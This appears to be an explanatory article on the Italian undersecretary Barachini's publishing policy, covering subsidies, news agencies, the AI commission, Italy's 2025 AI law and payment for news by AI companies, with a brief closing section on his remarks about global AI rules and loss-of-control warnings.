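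His solution became law in early 2023. The department keeps a list of news agencies of national importance and negotiates with them directly for general news, without a tender. For some other services, the state can still use ordinary procurement, which is open to agencies outside the list. A five-member committee sets the criteria for joining the list and for calculating what each agency receives.

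The department published the first list of agencies, for 2024 to 2026, on 10 November 2023, according to a memorandum by the agency DIRE that the Camera dei deputati (2024) published. That was just over a year after Barachini took office. The new system does more for plurality and stability than for competition, because agencies on the list no longer have to outbid one another for their main contracts. It also makes the committee's criteria very important, because an agency left off the list loses access to the negotiated contracts.

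His help for local media was more modest. The 2022 fund set aside €15 million for newsstands, in modernisation grants of up to €2,000. A later decree by the Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri added money under the 2024 budget law. On a visit to a newspaper and television group in Cagliari, Barachini called local channels "a strategic system for Italy" and said that some criteria for supporting publishers could change, without specifying which, L'Unione Sarda reported.

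### The European Media Freedom Act

The European Commission proposed the European Media Freedom Act in September 2022 to protect editorial independence and media pluralism across the EU. Barachini told two committees of the Chamber that he fully shared the act's spirit and principles but had reservations about many of its articles. Italpress' *Barachini Governo supporta Ue su pluralismo e libertà dei media* (2023) dates his remarks to 14 March 2023.

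In *Audizione del Sottosegretario di Stato alla Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri*, the text of his testimony, Barachini focused mainly on the draft rules for large online platforms. These required a platform to warn a professional news outlet before restricting its content. Barachini wanted the outlet to be able to argue its case before the restriction took effect. He also objected to letting platforms judge for themselves whether an outlet was independent, and proposed that a national regulator step in when a platform disputed an outlet's status. But he did not want to exempt the media from moderation altogether, because some outlets could then spread manipulated information freely.

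He was more protective of owners and the state. The draft left editors free to take individual editorial decisions. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, stated that this freedom applied once editors had agreed a general line with the owner, and he asked for the article itself to make this clear. He also wanted to limit the protection of journalists' sources, including protection against spyware, so that it would not stop the authorities from prosecuting crimes. These were respectable negotiating positions, though the one on owners would have suited any large media group, including Mediaset.

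He supported stable funding for public broadcasters and terms of office long enough to make their managers independent. But he was wary of a rule that would allow managers' dismissal only in exceptional cases. He said RAI's managers should still answer to the state as shareholder and to the parliamentary oversight commission, which he had chaired until five months earlier.

Barachini argued that Italian law already met much of the proposal, and he could cite detailed statutes on ownership concentration and state advertising. He did not discuss how politicians choose RAI's board, a significant omission in a hearing on media freedom, given the fight over Marcello Foa's appointment during Barachini's own chairmanship.

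### Paying for good information

By October 2025 Barachini was asking for European money as well. At an event in Brussels he said that "financing good information is much better than censoring bad information" (Bonini, 2025, *Barachini to Connact*). He argued that correcting a false story does not solve the problem, so governments should strengthen independent media beforehand. He also asked the European Commission to simplify its approval of state aid to the media.

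His emphasis had been different in 2022, when, as commission chairman, he wanted RAI to follow rules on its talk-show guests. Subsidies interfere less with what journalists say, but someone still has to decide which publishers deserve them. Italy's direct subsidies follow criteria set by law, while the extraordinary fund gives the government more discretion. The 2023 dispute showed how the government's choices can hurt publishers even without censorship.

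His complaint about delays was well founded. The government divided the 2023 fund in August 2023, but publishers could not apply for several of the grants until October 2024, after the Commission had approved them, as Di Vita explains in *Nuovi contributi per l'editoria al via in autunno*. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Editoria* reported that on 21 October 2026 Barachini called for the EU to exempt press subsidies from the long procedure, as it does support for culture and research. An exemption would get money to struggling papers sooner, but it would also remove an outside check on how governments treat competing publishers.

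Barachini was still undersecretary on 24 November 2026, when he said that the coming budget would fund paper costs and staff turnover in newsrooms, according to Italpress' *Editoria, Barachini "In manovra finanziamento per i costi della carta"* (2026). Publishers have received help with paper costs throughout his time in office. He inherited a tax credit for paper that an earlier government had revived in 2020 as an emergency measure for the pandemic. The credit was due to end in 2023, but Parliament extended it, and the department approved the list of recipients for 2024 in July 2025, according to Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri's *Approvazione dell'elenco dei soggetti cui è riconosciuto, per l'anno 2024* (2025).

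## What has he said and done about artificial intelligence?

Barachini told Parliament in March 2023 that AI was a new area to regulate and that people were only beginning to understand its effects, Italpress reported. That autumn his department set up a commission of experts to study how AI would affect journalism and publishing. It was officially named the AI commission on information, but the Italian press called it the "Algorithms Commission". The commission began work on 24 October, and its first task was a report for the government, according to *AI and media*, a notice from Studio Legale Finocchiaro, the law firm of one of the commission's members.

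Creatori di Futuro's *La fabbrica AI di San Pietro* noted that Barachini had wanted the commission. He gave it two aims: to defend copyright, with comments that could become the basis of a bill, and to defend original journalism and editors' responsibility for what they publish. The commission could only advise, and L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Algoritmi* (2024) warned that the government might ignore the experts. It added that Alessio Butti, the undersecretary for innovation, had appointed his own committee with similar subjects and aims.

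Barachini's department appointed Giuliano Amato, a former prime minister and former president of the Constitutional Court, as the first chairman. The choice was not partisan, since Amato was a veteran of the centre-left, but commentators made fun of it because he was 85 and had little to do with new technology. Meloni distrusted him because he had warned that Italian democracy could go the way of Hungary's and Poland's. At her year-end press conference she said that his appointment "was not my initiative". Amato resigned on 5 January 2024 and told *Corriere della Sera* that her criticism was the reason.

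The same day, Barachini named as successor Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches ethics at the Pontifical Gregorian University and was the only Italian on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. ANSA's *Father Benanti new president of AI Commission* (2024) quoted Barachini praising his "competence and balance". Benanti also sat on Butti's committee, so the two groups were less likely to contradict each other, but it was harder to see why the government needed both. Two weeks later, Barachini told the RAI oversight commission that newsrooms without journalists could soon exist, Agenzia Vista reported.

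### What the commission proposed

Between November 2023 and January 2024 the commission heard the newspaper publishers' federation FIEG, the journalists' federation FNSI, the Order of Journalists, Google, Meta, Microsoft and one journalist. It did not hear the associations of small publishers that were protesting against Barachini's subsidy rules that November.

The main proposal in the *Relazione sull'attività svolta* of the Commissione intelligenza artificiale per l'informazione was an Italian law requiring AI developers to keep an up-to-date register of the copyrighted news they had used. Developers train AI models on huge quantities of text from the web, and publishers usually cannot tell whether their articles were used, so they can neither sue nor sell a licence. The EU's AI Act, then close to adoption, would only require developers to publish a summary of their training material.

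The commission also wanted to make it easier for copyright owners to opt out. European copyright law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for "text and data mining", the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has reserved the right. The commission suggested standard wording for this, like the "reproduction reserved" notice that Italian newspapers print under their articles. Like some of the witnesses, it accepted OpenAI's argument that models need copyrighted material to perform well. It said it wanted to create a market in licences, rather than have publishers opt out en masse, which would make the models worse.

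Machine-made text is hard to detect, so the commission proposed that journalists digitally sign and time-stamp what they write, so that readers could recognise human work. It compared a signed article to a banknote, which anyone can check for security marks. The signature proves where an article came from, but not that it is true or that the journalist wrote it without help from a chatbot.

Finally, the commission urged the government to name a national AI authority or agency immediately, staffed with people who understood the technology. Later in 2024, Barachini said the government had incorporated the report into its AI bill, citing copyright, transparency about AI-made content and a new deepfake offence, according to Adnkronos.

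### What became law

The government approved the bill in April 2024, and the Senate gave it final approval on 17 September 2025. It became Law 132 of 2025, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), and took effect on 10 October. The law contains less of the commission's report than Barachini's remark suggests.

| The commission's proposal | Law 132 of 2025 |
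|---|---|
| Register of copyrighted news used in training | Not included |
| Simpler way to refuse use in training | Refers to the existing opt-out, without a standard formula |
| Digital marking of human-made news | Not included |
| National AI authority or agency | Gives the role to two existing government agencies |

The register had little chance once the government decided not to go beyond EU rules. The law adds no obligations to those in the AI Act, according to *In G.U. la nuova legge italiana sull’intelligenza artificiale*, a summary by the Sondrio bar association (Ordine degli Avvocati di Sondrio). A register would have been an additional obligation.

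The bill that went to the Senate had an article on identifying text, photographs, video and radio made with AI, but the version that reached the Chamber did not. Bartoli (2024), in *Audizione Commissione Cultura Camera*, told deputies on behalf of the Order that both the AI Act and the Italian bill would make AI-assisted journalism transparent and traceable. The AI Act requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, but it exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper that edits its machine-written articles therefore need not label them.

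The law's clearest novelty is a deepfake offence, punishable by one to five years in prison. It applies to anyone who harms a person by spreading, without that person's consent, AI-faked or altered images, video or voices that could pass for genuine. The law also provides for two to six years in prison for using AI to deceive people and so prevent them from exercising a political right such as voting. These provisions draw little on the commission's main recommendations, which were for platforms to adopt policies against manipulation before elections. They also protect victims more than readers, because they usually don't cover an invented news story that harms no particular person.

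The copyright changes are modest for newspapers, although *Il diritto d'autore e l'intelligenza artificiale*, an article in an Italian law journal, describes them as the law's most important innovation. The law now protects works of "human" ingenuity, including those made with AI's help if they result from the author's intellectual work. AI systems may mine text and data under the conditions that already applied. Copying in breach of those conditions is now a criminal offence, but the ordinary fine stops at about €2,000, which won't deter a company that spends billions on training models.

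Under another article of the law, AI must not harm the freedom and pluralism of the media or the accuracy and impartiality of information. Camera dei deputati (2025) lists this requirement among the law's principles, and it carries no penalty of its own.

Barachini was much more enthusiastic. On the day of the final vote, he told AGI (2025) that the AI revolution needed "guardrails" so that change could happen quickly and safely. He called the deepfake offence innovative by world standards and described stronger copyright as strategic for publishing, journalism and the creative industries. He also thanked Benanti and the commission for contributing to the text. He did not mention labels for AI-made content, which he had listed among the bill's merits a year earlier.

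But the Democratic Party voted against the bill in the Chamber, where it passed by 136 votes to 94. Deputati PD's *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025) said that the bill lacked funding and protection for workers, and risked being out of date from the start. Riccio (2025), a law professor at Salerno, attributed many of its mismatches with the AI Act to haste, because the government had approved its text before the EU published the final regulation. Being first had political value, but it made the law harder to apply.

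The government has since begun to fill in the details with two decrees on matters such as schools, employment, policing and liability, which the Consiglio dei Ministri (2026) gave preliminary approval on 10 June 2026. They confirm AgID, the agency for digital administration, and ACN, the cybersecurity agency, as the main AI authorities. Both work under the prime minister's supervision, although the commission had stressed that the AI Act requires such authorities to act independently. The package contains nothing on payment for news.

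### Should AI companies pay for news?

Once the law was in place, Barachini focused less on what Parliament should do and more on what technology companies owe publishers. Italpress' *Editoria, stop allo strapotere dei colossi tecnologici* (2026) reported on 21 October that he wanted payment for the content that AI uses. His commission had already made an economic argument that AI systems that compete with publishers while using their articles will impoverish those publishers, and will later have less good material to learn from.

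Italy already has a system for making platforms pay for news. A provision added to the copyright law in 2021, under an EU directive, entitles publishers to "fair compensation" (*equo compenso*) when online services use their articles. Links and very short extracts are free. If a publisher and a platform cannot agree on a sum within 30 days, either can turn to AGCOM, the communications regulator. AGCOM then has 60 days to choose the offer that fits its criteria or set a figure itself, and both sides can still go to court. The publisher passes on between 2 and 5 per cent of the compensation to the journalists.

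AGCOM adopted its criteria in January 2023. The calculation starts with the platform's advertising revenue from the publisher's articles and subtracts the publisher's revenue from readers the platform sends to its site. The publisher can receive up to 70 per cent of the difference. If a platform made €1 million in advertising from a newspaper's articles, and the newspaper made €400,000 from readers the platform sent, the newspaper could get at most €420,000.

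Meta challenged the system in court. It argued that the directive gives publishers a right to permit or forbid the use of their articles, not a guaranteed income, and that the Italian rules restrict its freedom to do business. The objection is serious because a platform has little freedom to decide that news is not worth paying for if a regulator can set the price. In December 2023 an administrative court in Rome asked the EU Court of Justice whether the Italian rules were compatible with EU law. On 17 June 2026 Barachini called the Court's ruling a turning point in the negotiations, according to a Quotidiano.net report summarised in Zazoom's *Barachini* (2026). His reaction suggests that the Court did not strike the system down.

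Whether the system covers AI probably depends on whether articles are used for training or in answers. The exception for text and data mining also limits the rights of press publishers, so a developer that copies articles under it owes them nothing. A publisher that has opted out can refuse or sell a licence, but it first has to find out that someone copied its work, which is why the missing register matters.

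The case for payment is stronger when a chatbot or search engine answers a question with material from that day's newspapers. FIEG told the commission that chatbots tend to reproduce portions of articles. The commission thought fair compensation could apply, but saw a practical obstacle in having to trace each answer to particular articles automatically and in real time. Tracing is easier with systems that look up web pages before they answer than with models that rely on their training alone. Even then, a summary in new words may copy nothing that the law protects, although it saves the reader a visit to the newspaper's site.

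AGCOM has taken a different approach to that problem. Its president, Giacomo Lasorella, took Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, to the European Commission, which supervises the largest search engines under the EU's Digital Services Act. "There is a systemic danger and nothing has been done to mitigate it," he told Biondi in an interview for *Google's AI puts publishers' business at risk*. In July 2026 he told Parliament that search engines were turning into "answer engines" that give users a ready-made summary instead of a range of sources. La Repubblica's *L'IA impoverisce l'informazione, pluralismo a rischio. Giganti web paghino gli editori* reported that he also wanted the web giants to pay publishers.

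Google has maintained that total clicks from its search results to websites have stayed fairly stable, but outsiders find this hard to check because Google holds the data. This is the best argument for Barachini's other demand, transparency. "We must overcome the opacity" of the big platforms, he said in Il Messaggero's *Equo compenso, l'appello di Barachini*, where he also asked for easier agreements between them and publishers. He returned to transparency on 15 October 2026, in Italpress' *Barachini "Dobbiamo sostenere il giornalismo e garantire la trasparenza nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale"*. AGCOM's *Delibera 127/26/CONS* (2026) gives another reason for transparency, which is that platforms are a basic gateway to news in Italy, yet users know little about the algorithms that determine what they see.

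The Berlusconi family's companies own news, films and books, so they would gain if AI developers had to pay for content. RAI and every rival publisher would also gain, and AGCOM's president wants developers to pay too. Barachini's position on AI and copyright is therefore weak evidence of favouritism towards Mediaset.

### Human control over the news

While the law was still a bill in Parliament, Barachini told an Adnkronos event that the aim was to balance technology with "certified and responsible" information and to keep it from leading to manipulation of the news. In 2026 he warned of this danger more sharply and tied it to elections.

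On 22 July 2026 Radio Radicale interviewed Barachini about a news site made with AI, the kind of newsroom that Benanti had described as a possibility two and a half years earlier. A week later the AI commission, which was still at work, heard from Lasorella. In his note on the hearing, Barachini named pluralism and responsibility as the main issues, according to a Prima Online headline.

Responsibility is the harder of the two for an automated site. A newspaper has a director who answers for its contents, and the Order of Journalists can discipline its members. If a site publishes whatever a model produces, the site still has an owner, but perhaps nobody decided that a given story was fit to publish.

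On 24 November Barachini warned that disinformation and manipulated content on international platforms could threaten democracy and interfere with election results. The same day he said that the press had answered the risks of AI with certified and authoritative news, according to another Quotidiano.net report carried by Zazoom. Two days later, at an Adnkronos event in Rome, he called AI "an exceptional tool" that needed governing in some fields, including the news. He said "human control is necessary" because the spread of false or distorted content was "a real democratic risk", according to Zazoom's *Ai Barachini Pcm* (2026).

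The position is reasonable, but "human control" can mean anything from a reporter using AI to search documents to an editor skimming a hundred machine-written articles in a morning. The commission, which the department itself had created, took a more practical view in its report. It praised the department's new contracts with news agencies, which require permanent jobs and minimum pay for journalists and pay more to agencies that employ more journalists. FNSI supported this approach. The contracts make replacing journalists with software more expensive for agencies that depend on the state, although they do not regulate AI.

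Human control also does little about the false content that Barachini fears most. People who run disinformation campaigns are not bound by an Italian newsroom's standards, and many work abroad. Reliable newspapers can give readers something better to believe, as he argues, but only if people read them. He seems to recognise this, since he also wants the public to understand AI better. Italpress' *Barachini "Aumentare la consapevolezza su opportunità e rischi dell'Ia* (2026) reported on 9 November that he was promoting a prize for people who help tell the story of innovation and AI.

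### Global rules and loss of control

Most of the AI risks Barachini addresses concern information: deepfakes, disinformation, unpaid use of copyrighted work, and the power of platforms. These relate to his office's work, but he has also briefly mentioned the larger fear that people could lose control of AI.

In September 2025 he said he had received an international appeal on AI to pass on to Meloni. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field who have warned that AI could escape human control. Barachini told AGI that Italy's law, with its "human-centric" approach, was already a first answer to the appeal. The law was a weak answer to Hinton's and Bengio's best-known fear, because it deals with how people use AI and does little to keep the most powerful systems under control.

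In an interview with *Corriere della Sera* on 17 September 2026, excerpted by Zazoom, Barachini discussed recent warnings about AI from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He said their alarm showed that a "breaking point" was approaching and that they recognised something obscure which "even they" would no longer be able to manage. He saw the warnings as a sign of new awareness rather than a decision to slow down. He was convinced that it was not too late, and wanted more investment in AI that improves people's lives.

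This remark is about loss of control, which he had not raised in his statements on the 2025 law. But he was interpreting what two company heads had said, and the remark does not show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

According to the interview's headline, he called for global rules and *un'intesa tra i grandi*, an agreement among "the big ones". In its summary, Zazoom takes this to mean the leading countries and adds that he gave no timetable or specific proposals. The phrase could also refer to AI companies, since he used *i grandi dell'intelligenza artificiale* for Amodei and Altman in the same interview.

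The difference matters because of an argument Meloni had made three days earlier, when she also called for global rules. Rossi (2026), in *AI, l’avvertimento di Meloni. Difesa della persona con regole globali*, highlighted her concern that the rules democracies use to protect people, data and freedoms could give an advantage to countries whose political systems lack such limits. Unlike a pact between American companies, an agreement that included those countries could ease that concern.
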